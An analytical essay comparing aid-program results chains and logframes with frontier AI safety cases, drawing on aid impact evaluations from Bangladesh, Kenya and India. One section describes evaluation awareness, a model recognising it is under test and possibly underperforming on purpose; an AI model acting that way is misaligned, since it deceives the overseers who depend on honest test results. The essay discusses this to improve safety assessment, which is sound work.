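# What results-chain planning in aid programs teaches about writing AI safety cases

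## What a results chain and a safety case contain

Foreign aid agencies pay for projects such as wells, schools and farm training in poorer countries. For more than fifty years, they have required planners to explain, before any money is released, how the spending should lead to a benefit. This explanation, called a results chain, sets out the sequence from inputs and activities, through outputs and outcomes, to a final goal. Companies that build the most capable AI models have recently started to write documents for a similar purpose, called safety cases. A safety case is a developer's structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting.

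A results chain can be compared to a safety case because readers of both must decide whether to go ahead before they can see the outcome, with only a chain of reasoning to go on. The comparison is only an analogy. Nobody seems to have studied the two kinds of document together, and some of their parts match much better than others.

### The logframe

The standard format for a results chain is the logical framework, or logframe, a one-page matrix that dates from 1969, when the US Agency for International Development (USAID) hired consultants to examine how it evaluated its projects. Practical Concepts Incorporated's *The Logical Framework* (1979), a manual from the consultants' firm, lists the problems they found. Plans had several objectives that were not clearly tied to the project's activities, and gave no clear picture of what success would look like. Managers agreed that projects were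 justified by their ultimate benefits, but did not want to be held responsible for those benefits because so much was outside their control. Without clear targets, evaluators used their own judgment of what was good or bad, so evaluations often ended in arguments.

Leon Rosenberg and Lawrence Posner were the main developers of the logical framework matrix, which drew on scientific method and on the management of early satellite launches and the Polaris submarine. USAID used the matrix in 30 country programs in 1970 and 1971, and Canada's aid agency decided in 1975 to apply it worldwide. *Logical Frameworks* (Gasper, 2000) reports that nearly all aid funders used it by then, and that in most cases it was compulsory.

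Here is an invented logframe for a project that drills wells in twenty villages. Planners read it from the bottom row up.

| Objective | Indicator | Source of data | Assumptions for the next step up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Goal:** fewer small children fall ill with diarrhea | Clinic cases among under-fives fall by a third in three years | Clinic registers | |
| **Purpose:** households drink clean water all year | In 80% of households, stored water is free of fecal bacteria in both wet and dry seasons | Water tests by the district health office | Children catch most of these infections from water, not from food or dirty hands |
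| **Outputs:** twenty working handpumps and a trained repairer in each village | All pumps deliver water at handover; all repairers pass a practical test | Site inspection | Families prefer the pumps to the river; spare parts stay on sale; water stays clean between pump and cup |
| **Inputs:** money, a drilling crew, a training course | Spending and staff days | Project accounts | Groundwater lies within reach of the drill |

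The four rows are the four levels of the original USAID version. Later versions differ a little but keep the same idea. *The use and abuse of the logical framework approach* (Bakewell and Garbutt, 2005) gives a typical one, in which the purpose has become "outcomes" and activities have their own row.

Read from the bottom up, a logframe is a series of causal predictions, which aid planners call the vertical logic. If the project has the inputs, it will produce the outputs; if it produces the outputs, it will achieve the purpose; and so on. The manual treats each "if-then" as a hypothesis and uses a commuter to explain the assumptions column. Someone who catches the usual bus will get to work on time, assuming the bus doesn't break down and there are no traffic delays. In a plan or an argument, an assumption is a condition that must hold for one step to lead to the next. In a logframe, it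 is also a condition that the project does not control.

The rule that joins the rows is then:

> objectives at one level + assumptions at that level → objectives at the next level

According to Practical Concepts Incorporated, the left-hand side of this rule has to "constitute sufficient conditions to achieve the next higher level". If a planner can imagine the pumps working, every listed assumption holding, and families still drinking dirty water, then something is missing from the row. The rule also helps explain why long chains are fragile. Suppose the three steps in the water project have a 95%, an 80% and a 60% chance of holding, each given that the step below it held. (The manual expects uncertainty to grow toward the top.) The chance of reaching the goal is then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 46%, even though each step is more likely than not to hold.

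The manual relaxes its own rule at the last step, from purpose to goal. It describes the purpose as one of several conditions necessary for the goal, with other projects supplying the rest, so the top prediction is only that the project will *contribute*. This is realistic, but it makes the most important claim on the page the hardest to refute.

The manual uses a rice project that needs rain to show how a planner should handle a doubtful assumption. "Adequate rainfall" is too vague to check, so the planner has to find out how much rain the crop needs and in which months, then look at the climate records. If they show too many dry years, the planner can add irrigation, find another project to provide it, lower the targets, or abandon the project. Users of ZOPP, a later German planning method built on the logframe, called an outside influence a "killer factor" if it was bad enough to call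 for a redesign or cancellation. This is also called a "killer assumption", meaning one that is both essential and unlikely to hold.

The horizontal logic, read *across* the page, gives each objective an indicator and a source of data. An indicator is an observable measure of whether the project has reached the objective. It shows a change without causing it, as a thermometer shows that water is getting hotter but does not heat it. A good indicator specifies a quantity, a quality and a date. It must also be independent of the row below, and the manual calls violations of this rule one of the most common weaknesses in logframes. For example, a finished clinic with doctors in it does not show that anyone has received health care. In the water project, a count of working pumps does not measure the quality of the water people drink.

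(There is some disagreement about where the assumptions belong. Bakewell and Garbutt put them in the horizontal logic, presumably because they sit in a column. Gasper puts them in the vertical logic. Gasper's version makes more sense, since an assumption is half of a causal prediction and has nothing to do with how anyone measures the result.)

### What theories of change added

A theory of change is a diagram or narrative that explains how and why planners expect a program to achieve its goal. It comes from the same family of evaluation methods as the logframe. *Review of the use of 'Theory of Change' in international development* (Vogel, 2012), a study for the UK's aid ministry, drew on interviews with staff of 25 organizations. It found no agreed definition, but it did find agreement on the minimum contents: the context and the other people with influence there, the long-term change and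 who benefits from it, the expected sequence of changes, the assumptions, and a diagram with a written summary. Many interviewees saw this as a return to the analysis that the logframe's inventors had wanted, before the matrix became a contractual form.

Still, the theory of change added some things. It can show several routes to the goal, while the matrix has room for only one. It can also fill in what the interviewees called the "missing middle", the many steps between a project's immediate results and the large benefit in the top row. And it expands "assumptions" beyond outside events, such as rain, to include planners' own beliefs about how change happens.

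One of Vogel's cases is a British-funded road program in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Earlier programs there had built roads, but it was very unclear whether development had followed. So the team asked what else would have to happen for roads to lead to development. They produced a daunting list of conditions that the program could not meet by itself. They also identified a harm that a standard logframe has no cell for: the program would probably increase the timber trade.

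A logframe also has no cell for the reason an action should lead to a change. The charity CARE International had staff on peacebuilding projects complete the sentence "If we take x action, then y change will result, because…", and then look for evidence for what they had written. A logframe has cells for the first two clauses but not the third, so a planner can list the outputs, the purpose and the assumptions without giving a reason to think that the outputs will achieve the purpose.

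### The safety case

A safety case, on the other hand, is mostly "because". Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, uses the broader term "assurance case" for any document of this type, whatever the property at stake, and divides it into three elements:

- a **claim**, which states the property that the writer wants to establish (for a safety case, usually the absence of some specific harm);
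- **evidence** about how engineers designed and built the system and how it behaved in tests;
- an **argument** that this evidence is enough to establish the claim.

The argument has its own hierarchy, in which each step justifies one claim with evidence, smaller claims (subclaims), or both. In Rushby's simplest illustration, the top claim rests on one piece of evidence and one subclaim, which rests on two more pieces of evidence. Real cases can have many steps, and writers often draw them as diagrams. The two common notations, Claims-Argument-Evidence and Goal Structuring Notation, differ mostly in box shapes and arrow direction.

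The older way to assure a system was to comply with a list. The guidelines for software on commercial airplanes, for example, have 71 objectives for the most critical programs, but they don't explain why meeting all 71 makes the software safe. Although this approach has worked very well for airplanes, a list is based on experience with past systems and may miss ways a new kind of system can fail. An engineer who has to write an explicit argument for safety can fit the reasons to the system at hand, and a reviewer can challenge them.

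The reasons never amount to proof. Rushby calls the steps inductive, meaning that each should strongly justify its claim but could still be wrong. The argument can also depend on assumptions. For example, an engineer might argue that a part is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two, which assumes that there is no fourth mode. Rushby sees little difference between such an assumption and any other subclaim, since the conclusion needs all of them to be true. A safety case therefore lacks the logframe's distinction between what a manager delivers and what a manager only hopes for. Safety case reviewers use the word "defeater" for a specific reason why a claim, a step or a piece of evidence might be wrong.

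According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry began formally using safety cases in 1965. That was a few years before USAID's consultants drew their matrix. Carmakers, hospitals and the managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted safety cases. The definition the paper uses limits a safety case's claim to a given application in a given operating environment, so nobody can write one for a system in general.

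### Who writes safety cases for AI, and why

Interest in safety cases for frontier AI (roughly, the most capable general-purpose models of the day) grew in 2024, when the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety policies. In February 2026 Anthropic published its first *Risk Report*, which covers all of its models and their safeguards. A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the risks from its models, often structured as a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

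Part of the reason is legal. OpenAI wrote its other main document of the year, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. In it, the company commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and to listing foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding. This list is very close to an assumptions column. Under the California law, SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have the power to check. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect this arrangement to produce evidence for later policy, and report that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

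Feakins and colleagues, writing from safety engineering, object that AI developers have adopted the name "safety case" but left out much of the practice. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design, and keep it up to date until they retire the system. The published AI work mostly concerns the decision to release a finished model, and the argument tends to be that testers looked for problems and didn't find any. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that the tests at the end are only one part of the case. The criticism is fair, and OpenAI's interest in safety cases for training partly addresses it.

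### The two side by side

The most common kind of safety argument for AI so far is the inability argument, that a model is safe because it isn't capable of causing the harm in question. Anthropic made one in its February report, judging that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet help well-resourced groups produce novel chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk as low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

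The example here is a simpler one, also invented, with a threshold adapted from OpenAI's risk tiers:

- **Claim:** the model cannot give a novice serious help in making a known biological weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 already offered.
  - **Subclaim 1:** At the points where novices get stuck, the model adds little. *Evidence:* a trial in which novices attempt harmless stand-in tasks, half of them with the model and half without.
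  - **Subclaim 2:** The testers saw the model at its best. *Evidence:* a record of the prompts, tools and extra training that they tried.
  - **Subclaim 3:** The tasks in the trial cover the hard parts of the real work. *Evidence:* a review by outside biologists.
- **Assumptions:** the model did not hold back during the trial, and nobody will make it much more capable after release.

The argument is that a novice would need help at certain points, that the trial covered those points, and that the model was no real help there even at its best. The conclusion is that a novice with the model is about as likely to fail as one without it.

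| Part | Water project | AI safety case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the document is meant to support | Goal: fewer children fall ill | Top claim: no serious help with a biological weapon |
| Stages on the way | Outputs and purpose | Subclaims |
| What joins the stages | An if-then prediction; in a theory of change, also a "because" | An argument step, with its reasons written out |
| What has to hold besides | Assumptions outside the project's control (families prefer the pumps) | Assumptions, inside or outside the developer's control (the model did not hold back) |
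| What people measure | Indicator: bacteria in stored water | Test result: novices' success with and without the model |
| Where the data come from | Health office tests, clinic registers | Trial records, expert reviews |
| What would sink it | A killer assumption | A defeater that nobody can answer |
| What goes in at the start | Money, crew, training course | No good match |

The bottom row is empty on the right because the arrows in a logframe's vertical logic are causal, while those in an inability argument are evidential. Pumps produce clean water, and clean water produces healthier children. The novices' failure in the trial, by contrast, is a reason to believe that the model is harmless, much as a clean water sample is a reason to believe that the pumps work. An inability argument is therefore more like a document-length version of the logframe's horizontal logic, which concerns whether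 an indicator is a good sign of the thing it stands for. Arguments about safeguards, however, contain causal predictions of the kind that aid planners routinely write, such as "The filter will block the request, so the attacker will get no answer." Lessons from aid about broken causal links should therefore apply best to arguments about safeguards, and lessons about bad indicators to arguments about inability.

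### Three differences

*Aid planners claim that a good thing will happen, while developers claim that a bad thing will not.* If the wells work, someone can count the healthy children, but no count can establish that a harm will never occur. To do that, as Rushby says of safety in general, engineers would have to consider all the circumstances a system will meet and everything that could go wrong, with limited time and money. Aid planners have little practice at this. Safety cases are entirely about negative and unintended effects, which, as Gasper points out, logframes omit.

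The harm also depends on a chain of steps, though. An attacker has to find instructions, get materials, do the work and use the result, and if any one of those steps reliably fails, the harm does not happen. So multiplying the probabilities of the steps, which lowered the water project's estimated chance of success, also lowers the estimated chance of harm, provided that the developer has thought of every route to it.

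*Aid has thousands of finished projects to learn from.* The logframe has been in use since 1970, and evaluators can compare what planners predicted with what happened. Risk reports are less than a year old, and the catastrophes they concern have not occurred, so there are no outcomes to compare with the predictions. People came to trust airplane software guidelines through a long record of safe flights. Frontier AI has no such record, and since each new model differs from the last, it isn't clear how useful one would be.

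*An AI model may respond to being assessed.* A borehole gives the same water whether or not an inspector is present, but a model may recognize that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness, and it may make the model's behavior in the test a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. OpenAI already includes it in the lowest of its three tiers for loss-of-control risk. One example in that tier is a model that can understand, if prompted, that it is under evaluation, and that may subtly underperform when instructed to. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among the limitations of its analysis that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

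People in aid projects also behave differently when an evaluator visits, but an evaluator who distrusts the villagers' answers can still test the water. The inability argument above assumes that the model did not hold back. That assumption is about the model being tested, so more tests of the same kind won't settle it.

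## Whether the causal links stated in aid plans held when tested

Each arrow in a results chain is a prediction that an evaluator can check. An impact evaluation estimates a program's effect by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the program, but it may not show why the effect was large, small or zero. To find out why, the evaluator also has to measure the intermediate steps in the chain.

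*Theory-Based Impact Evaluation* (White, 2009) describes a national farm advice service in Kenya. Under the plan, research stations would develop better methods, advisers would learn them and pass them on, and farmers would grow more. World Bank evaluators found no effect on yields. The new methods had never reached the advisers, who were recommending practices that most farmers had followed for years.

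### Delivery and theory

The Kenyan farmers never heard about the new methods, so the result doesn't show that the methods were bad. In 1997, the American evaluation scholar Carol Weiss distinguished "implementation theory" from "program theory". *Carol Weiss and Program Theory* explains that implementation theory covers how staff carry out a program, on the assumption that results will follow if they do so as planned and well enough. Program theory covers how people respond to the service after it is delivered, and why their response should lead to the outcome. Edward Suchman had already distinguished two corresponding kinds of failure in 1967. He called it implementation failure when staff did not do what the plan described, and theory failure when they did but the expected change did not follow.

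Safeguards on an AI model can fail in the same two ways. A developer may not run a filter the way the safety case describes, or may run it as described while attackers get their answers by another route. Better management might fix the first problem but not the second.

### A nutrition project, link by link

Evaluators measured unusually many of the causal links in the Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project, a pilot that the government ran with World Bank support from the mid-1990s. Local women weighed small children every month, gave extra food to those who were badly malnourished or had stopped growing properly, and advised mothers on feeding. Pregnant women also got food and advice. The planners expected most of the benefit to come from the advice, because they believed that bad feeding habits caused at least as much malnutrition as poverty did. There was some support for this belief,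 since even the richest fifth of families had malnourished children and many women deliberately ate less during pregnancy.

*Maintaining Momentum to 2015?*, a 2005 report by the World Bank's evaluation department, tested this chain retrospectively. Nobody had set up a suitable comparison group at the start, so the evaluators built one by matching children in the project's survey data with similar children in a national nutrition survey. They also used survey data from the charity Save the Children and commissioned interviews with 150 people in four communities, two of them outside the project. The last column of this table applies Weiss's distinction to their findings.

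| Link in the chain | What the evaluators found | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mothers bring their children to be weighed | Over 90% did, at least sometimes | Held |
| Staff give food to the right children | About 70% of eligible children got none | Delivery failed |
| Children stay for the full three months | 26% of those enrolled did | Delivery failed |
| Mothers of these children get advice | Over a third had received none | Delivery failed in part |
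| Advice improves knowledge | 63% of women knew to give a newborn the first milk, against 52% elsewhere | Held |
| Mothers can act on what they know | Many lacked the time, the money or the authority | Theory failed |
| Extra food is eaten on top of normal meals | 32% of pregnant women shared theirs, and many of the rest ate no more than usual | Theory failed, helped by poor delivery |
| Weight gained in pregnancy makes babies heavier | The project added about 1 kg to mothers and, on the higher estimate, 80 g to babies | Theory mostly failed |

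The project cut malnutrition by at most 5%, against targets of 40% for severe malnutrition and 25% for moderate malnutrition. White, who led the study, later summarized the result as no impact overall. The two descriptions differ less than they seem to, because the effect was small but detectable halfway through the project, and most of the estimates were no longer statistically significant by the end.

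The World Bank report separates weak links from missing ones. A link is weak if staff carry out the step but it doesn't work well. For example, most of the women who ran the weighing sessions could not tell from a growth chart which children to enroll, which is a training problem. A link is missing if the design doesn't account for the step, and this project had two missing links. The planners aimed their advice at mothers, but only one woman in five decided alone about her own and her children's health. Men did the shopping, and in many homes a mother-in-law ran the household. One group of women told the investigators, "When our mothers-in-law have passed then perhaps we will do these things." The planners also concentrated on weight gain during pregnancy, though a mother's weight *before* pregnancy has more influence on the baby's weight.

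Someone could probably have spotted the first missing link in advance. White got the idea of looking at mothers-in-law from the anthropological literature, notably a 1992 study, published three years before the World Bank appraised the project. A reader of the plan who asked who buys the food might have found the link without that literature. The rule that each row of a logframe must be sufficient for the next is meant to prompt such questions, but it works only if someone involved in the planning knows how the households are run.

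The chain did work for some people. Extra food helped the most malnourished children, and babies of poorly nourished mothers were about 270 g heavier. The evidence that advice improved children's nutrition was weak. So the food did more good than the counseling, although counseling was central to the designers' theory and they reportedly intended the food as little more than a demonstration for mothers. In a simulation, the evaluators estimated that giving families rice would have saved lives at about half the project's final cost per life.

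### When weak delivery hides the theory

India's Total Sanitation Campaign, which began in 1999, subsidized household latrines and tried to persuade villagers to use them. This was meant to keep feces away from water, hands and flies, so that children would get less diarrhea. The campaign also paid for village murals showing these routes of infection. Earlier reviews had suggested that better sanitation could reduce diarrhea by 22% to 36%, though most of the underlying studies were of poor quality.

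*Effectiveness of a rural sanitation programme on diarrhoea, soil-transmitted helminth infection* (Clasen, Boisson and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial in 100 villages in Odisha. Fifty villages, chosen at random, got a sanitation campaign run by the charity WaterAid and local organizations, while the other 50 waited. Each group had between 4,500 and 5,000 households. The share of households with a latrine rose from 9% to 63% in the campaign villages and from 8% to 12% in the others.

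The campaign succeeded if judged by the number of latrines, but only 38% of households had a working latrine, and only 36% had a working one that showed signs of use. Freeman, Majorin and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of a rural sanitation programme on safe disposal*, found that just 10% of households in the campaign villages disposed safely of small children's feces, up from 1% before the trial. Stored drinking water was no cleaner than in the comparison villages, which had not yet received the campaign. In the campaign villages, 8.8% of children under five had had diarrhea in the previous week, against 9.1% in the comparison villages. Allowing for chance, the result is compatible with a reduction of up to 17%, which is still less than earlier reviews had suggested.

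Much of this happened because the campaign was not delivered as planned. Boisson, Sosai and colleagues (2014), in *Promoting latrine construction and use in rural villages practicing open defecation*, followed the campaign as it happened. Villagers were supposed to begin by walking through the village together and mapping where people defecated, but almost no household remembered this happening. In many villages, the "mapping exercise" consisted of a worker and two or three committee members sketching a map on paper. There was also no strong evidence that villages where more people knew about these activities had built more latrines. The subsidy may have been the main reason people built them, in which case even the link that partly held did so for a different reason from the one in the plan.

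It is harder to say whether the theory failed too. Clasen and colleagues looked separately at households with a working latrine and at villages where at least half of the households had one. Neither group had clearly less diarrhea, although the children were slightly heavier for their age. This is weak evidence against the theory, because only 11 of the 50 villages reached that coverage, the families with working latrines had partly selected themselves, and a child with a latrine at home can still catch an infection from neighbors without one. Since the campaign barely changed children's exposure to feces, the trial could not test whether a large drop in exposure would prevent diarrhea.

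The trial is better evidence about the effects of the campaign than about those of latrines. Latrine coverage in these villages was lower than planned but similar to what the campaign achieved elsewhere in India, so delivery was about as good as a planner could have expected.

### Good delivery, wrong theory

In community-driven development, a funder gives a community a grant, and its members choose, build and maintain something with the money, such as a school or a water supply. The World Bank lent $1.3 billion a year for these programs between 2000 and 2008. The theory was that better infrastructure would improve health and schooling, and that making decisions together would lead people to trust each other more and govern themselves better.

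*Community-driven development* (White, Menon and Waddington 2018) combined 25 impact evaluations covering 23 programs in 21 countries. The early links in the infrastructure branch of the results chain held. Communities built a lot of small infrastructure, generally to the same standard as other builders. At the later links, the effects on health were weak and those on education mostly insignificant, apparently because a new building often needed other things to be useful, and the programs did not always supply them. Water projects were the exception, as they clearly reduced the time people spent fetching water.

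The second branch had little or no effect. White and colleagues write that "people participated in making bricks, not decisions." Many people heard about the program, fewer took part in the meeting, and fewer still spoke or had any say in the decision. Women were half as likely as men to know about the program.

The same thing happened in one country after another, which suggests that the planners were wrong about how people respond to an invitation to a public meeting, rather than that staff failed at their job of getting people to participate. The planners may also have reversed cause and effect. Close-knit communities are more likely to apply for this kind of money, so a simple comparison will show more trust where there are projects, even if the projects did nothing to create it. A more recent World Bank (2024) paper reports that it is still unclear whether such projects widen people's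 social networks or change their norms, and doubtful that anyone should expect this in so short a time.

### Chains that held

Other programs in Bangladesh did much better. Fewer than 2% of children were immunized in the early 1980s, and by 1990 almost half were fully vaccinated in their first year. The World Bank report estimates that vaccines prevented roughly two million child deaths over two decades, at $100 to $300 per life. This chain is short, and medical research had already established its last link. Gasper makes a similar point about iodine supplements, which are known to reduce child deaths where people lack iodine. Planners who bring the supplements to one more district need to show that people are getting them, but don't need to prove again that they work.

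The girls' school stipend had a longer chain. From 1994, girls in rural areas received a payment for attending secondary school if they came on at least 75% of school days, kept passing grades and stayed unmarried. Secondary enrollment rose quickly, and children of women with secondary schooling were much less likely to die young. The evaluators worked through the chain in numbers:

- The World Bank's share of the money paid for about 200,000 girls.
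- These girls would go on to have about 660,000 children.
- At 25 fewer deaths per 1,000 births, that would mean 16,500 deaths averted.
- But only two in ten of the girls would have stayed out of school without the stipend, so the estimate falls to 3,300.

Every link held, but the second calculation gives a result one-fifth the size of the first because most of the money went to girls who would have gone to school anyway. The evidence for the last link is also weaker than any in the Odisha trial. The evaluators compared mothers with different amounts of schooling in household surveys and adjusted for wealth and other differences, but educated mothers may differ in ways the surveys missed. White, writing about cash payments for schooling in general, cautions that they make families want to send their children to school, but that the children may not learn more if the schools are bad.

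The World Bank paid to train about 14,000 traditional birth attendants. The training appears to have saved newborns at a cost of $220 to $800 per life, but it had little effect on deaths among mothers. The causal link from training to fewer maternal deaths depended on the assumption that women with serious complications could get emergency care in a hospital, and there was too little of it.

These cases fit two explanations of why some chains worked and others didn't. The World Bank evaluators lean toward the first, which is length, arguing that a longer chain gives outside events more chances to interfere. The second is how much people had to change their behavior. The nutrition advice required families to change their daily habits and the balance of power at home, while a vaccination requires a parent to turn up a few times.

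### The arithmetic of a chain

The argument about length rests on the same multiplication that gave the water project a 46% chance of reaching its goal. If five links each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 59%, provided that the links are independent, meaning that the success of one doesn't affect the odds of the others. Counting the arrows in a diagram can badly understate how many things have to go right, because a single link may depend on several assumptions. A plan with four links that each need two assumptions to be true depends on eight conditions. If each assumption independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true is 43%.

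Links in real programs are rarely independent. In the Bangladesh project, living with a mother-in-law made women in conservative districts less likely to attend the weighing sessions, and it made the advice harder for women to follow. When one cause weakens several links, failures cluster in the same places. For example, suppose each link has a 97.5% chance of holding in the 80% of districts that are well run, and a 60% chance in the rest. Each link still holds 90% of the time on average. But the chance that all five hold is 72%, compared with 59% if the links were independent, because more of the failures occur in districts where another link has already failed.

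| How the conditions are related | All five hold | All eight hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They all fail together or not at all | 90% | 90% |
| They share a cause, as in the example | 72% | 66% |
| They are independent | 59% | 43% |
| No two ever fail together | 50% | 20% |

The 72% is an average across well-run districts, where the chance is 88%, and badly run ones, where it is 8%. A planner who knows which type of district the project is in should use that district type's figure instead of the average. The case in the bottom row is less common, but something like it can happen when links compete for the same budget and spending money to fix one weakens another.

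The "90%" is also ambiguous. The planner might mean that the link holds in 90% of all cases, and then the table applies. Or the planner might mean that it has a 90% chance of holding *given that everything below it has worked*. In that case, the chance that all five links hold is 59%, however dependent they are, because the conditional probabilities already account for the dependence. People who estimate a chain one step at a time often mean the second without saying so. A safety case that put a percentage on each subclaim would have the same ambiguity.

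Solem wrote in 1987 that, in USAID's experience with the logframe, designs whose links had looked adequate "have come up short" "in the vast majority of circumstances". Gasper, who quotes this, explains that a plan falls short if even one link fails. Solem's remark is an impression, not a count, but arithmetic shows how it could be true even if each link was likely to hold. If plans had five independent links, each with a 90% chance of holding, most plans would succeed. If each link had about a 72% chance, four plans in five would fall short. A reviewer who approved such links one by one, because each would probably hold, could easily approve a plan that would probably fail.

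Most of the links above held only in part, which this account misses by treating a link as either holding or breaking. If each of five steps reaches 90% of the people who got through the step before, 59% of those who started reach the end, and the program still delivers a bit more than half of the planned benefit. But where the goal depends on a threshold, partial losses can do as much damage as a broken link. If a village has to stop nearly all open defecation before its children are safer, working latrines in 38% of homes may protect them little more than having none.

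### How few chains anyone has tested

These cases show where links can break, but not how often they do. White counted only a handful of rigorous impact evaluations in reviews from around 2006 and noted that few of them tested the whole chain. White expected hundreds more evaluations within five years. Evaluations often came long after programs were funded. Funders expanded community-driven programs rapidly in the 1990s, before many good studies of them existed. India's sanitation campaign had been running for more than ten years when the Odisha trial began, and according to Clasen and colleagues, no one had yet run a randomized trial of whether sanitation prevents diarrhea.

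The tested links are also not a fair sample. An evaluator needs a comparison group, which is easier to find for latrines in a hundred villages than for a reform of a country's finance ministry. Managers can resist a proposed evaluation, and in White's experience they most often say that this is not the right time, because they have just redesigned the program or the minister has changed. Some of the worst failures never get an impact evaluation. When the Bangladesh nutrition project became a national program on the same model, it ran into such trouble that it closed early. The planned impact study was shelved because the lack of impact was already obvious.

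Selection could also work the other way, since people are more likely to commission a careful study of a program they already doubt. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

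## Whether better-specified aid plans had better outcomes

Few aid projects get an impact evaluation, but the World Bank rates nearly every project it finishes. The project's manager writes a completion report and rates the outcome on a six-point scale, from "highly unsatisfactory" to "highly satisfactory". Staff of the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group then review the report and give their own rating. Researchers can use thousands of these ratings to study whether projects with better plans had better outcomes.

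Since 2006, the Bank's evaluation group has rated projects' monitoring and evaluation (M&E), meaning their indicators, the data that staff collected on them, and how staff used the data. The Bank doesn't rate the results chain separately, and this is the closest rating it has. *What Difference Does Good Monitoring & Evaluation Make to World Bank Project Performance?* (Raimondo, 2016) used the ratings of 1,385 loan projects to test whether good M&E helps projects succeed, as aid agencies had claimed for twenty years.

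### Comparing similar projects

Evaluators rate a project's monitoring and evaluation (M&E) as negligible, modest, substantial or high. Raimondo coded their written reasons for 39 "high" ratings and 254 "negligible" ones to find out what they were rewarding. Projects rated high had a plan for collecting data before work began, used the government's existing data systems where possible, and made clear who was responsible. Their managers used the data to find bottlenecks. Projects rated negligible often had no plan for early data, or one too ambitious to carry out, and their results chains were weak or missing. So the results chain affects the rating, but a project with an excellent chain and nobody to collect the data would still score badly.

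The raw association is very strong. The evaluation group gave one of the three unsatisfactory ratings to 60% of projects with negligible M&E and to none of those with high M&E. But a competent government might produce both good data and good results, so Raimondo compared similar projects, using a method called propensity score matching:

1. Count "substantial" and "high" M&E as good, and the rest as poor.
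2. Estimate each project's probability of having good M&E from its size, expected length, number of managers and sector, the country's policies, and how well the borrowing government did its part.
3. Match each project that had good M&E with projects that had about the same probability of it but ended up with poor M&E.
4. Compare the average outcome ratings of the two groups.

If two projects each had a 40% chance of good M&E and only one got it, the method treats that difference as if it were luck. This is reasonable only if step 2 includes everything important that affects both M&E and outcomes.

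Projects with good M&E scored 0.14 to 0.40 points higher on average, depending on who rated the outcome and how Raimondo matched the projects. (Raimondo's summary gives the lower figure as 0.13.) A difference of 0.4 is equivalent to 40 in every 100 projects moving up one step, for example from "moderately satisfactory" to "satisfactory".

| Comparison | Outcome rated by the evaluation group | Outcome rated by the project team |
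| --- | --- | --- |
| Good M&E against poor, matched projects | 0.33 to 0.40 points higher | 0.14 to 0.17 points higher |
| "Modest" M&E against "negligible" | 0.24 points higher | 0.11 points higher (may be chance) |
| "High" M&E against "substantial" | 0.74 points higher | 0.46 points higher (may be chance) |
| Good M&E against poor, same manager | Odds of success 85% higher | Odds of success 178% higher |

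Raimondo suggests there may be a tipping point, since the largest gain came with the step up to "high" M&E. This is possible, but so few projects had high M&E that the estimate is very imprecise.

Two of the strongest predictors of good M&E used in the matching were ratings of the government's performance, which the evaluation group gave after the project ended. If good M&E helped the government perform better, matching on these ratings hides part of that benefit. But if evaluators gave projects they liked higher marks for everything, the matching removes some of that bias. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

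### Judging a plan by its own objectives

A more serious problem is that the outcome ratings are partly circular, because evaluators judge each project against its own stated objectives. Bulman, Kolkma and Kraay (2015) point out in *Good Countries or Good Projects?* that some of the variation in ratings may therefore come from how ambitious the objectives were. They see no way around this, because no absolute standard would fit thousands of projects as different as highways and health clinics.

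Suppose two teams drill the same wells in similar villages, and just as many children fall ill as before. If one team promised twenty working pumps and the other promised healthier children, only the first has met its objective, although their work and results were the same. Evaluators also consider whether objectives were relevant to the country's needs, which should discourage trivial ones, but they would probably accept "twenty working pumps" as relevant.

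The Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2024* (2024) warns that projects with modest objectives, such as wider access to a service, may be rated successful without evidence of any larger benefit. In countries affected by conflict or weak government, a growing share of projects have had such objectives since 2020, and they received significantly higher ratings than other projects there. For example, getting more children into school does not necessarily mean that they learn more, although keeping the schools open may be a sensible aim in itself in some of these countries.

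The evidence is circular too, because much of it comes from the project's own monitoring. Under the "no benefit of the doubt" rule, evaluators must lower the outcome rating if the evidence for success is weak. A project that worked but kept poor records can therefore get the same rating as one that failed. The same evaluator rates both the monitoring and evaluation (M&E) and the outcome, and a reviewer will question a high outcome rating next to a low M&E rating. The rating rules therefore create some of the association that Raimondo found.

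This is why Raimondo also used the project teams' ratings. The teams rate the outcome before anyone rates the M&E, and they are not bound by the evaluators' no-benefit-of-the-doubt rule. In their ratings, the advantage of good M&E was less than half as large. The obvious explanation is that much of the advantage in the evaluators' ratings came from how evaluators rate, but Raimondo also suggests that teams may judge success more by what they saw on the ground than by formal data. The teams' ratings are also an imperfect test, because they use the same objectives and much of the same data, and some teams may try to guess what the evaluators will accept. Among projects under the same manager, the association was stronger in the teams' ratings, which Raimondo calls surprising. This result is hard to explain by the evaluators' rating method alone.

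Missing evidence may also matter less than it used to. The Independent Evaluation Group reported in a summary of its 2023 results that 18% of projects were rated low for achieving their objectives, mostly because they missed well-defined targets rather than because evidence was insufficient. But this rating depends partly on how well the indicators fit the objectives, so better indicators can raise it directly.

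In *Impact Evaluation Helps Deliver Development Projects*, Legovini, Di Maro and Piza looked at whether projects spent their money on schedule, rather than at outcome ratings. They found that the gap between planned and actual spending was about half as large in projects that had an impact evaluation. They suggest that the evaluations may have given staff a clearer plan and better data for corrections, or that people worked harder because someone was watching. This is better evidence that evaluation helps delivery, but it doesn't show that the projects did any good.

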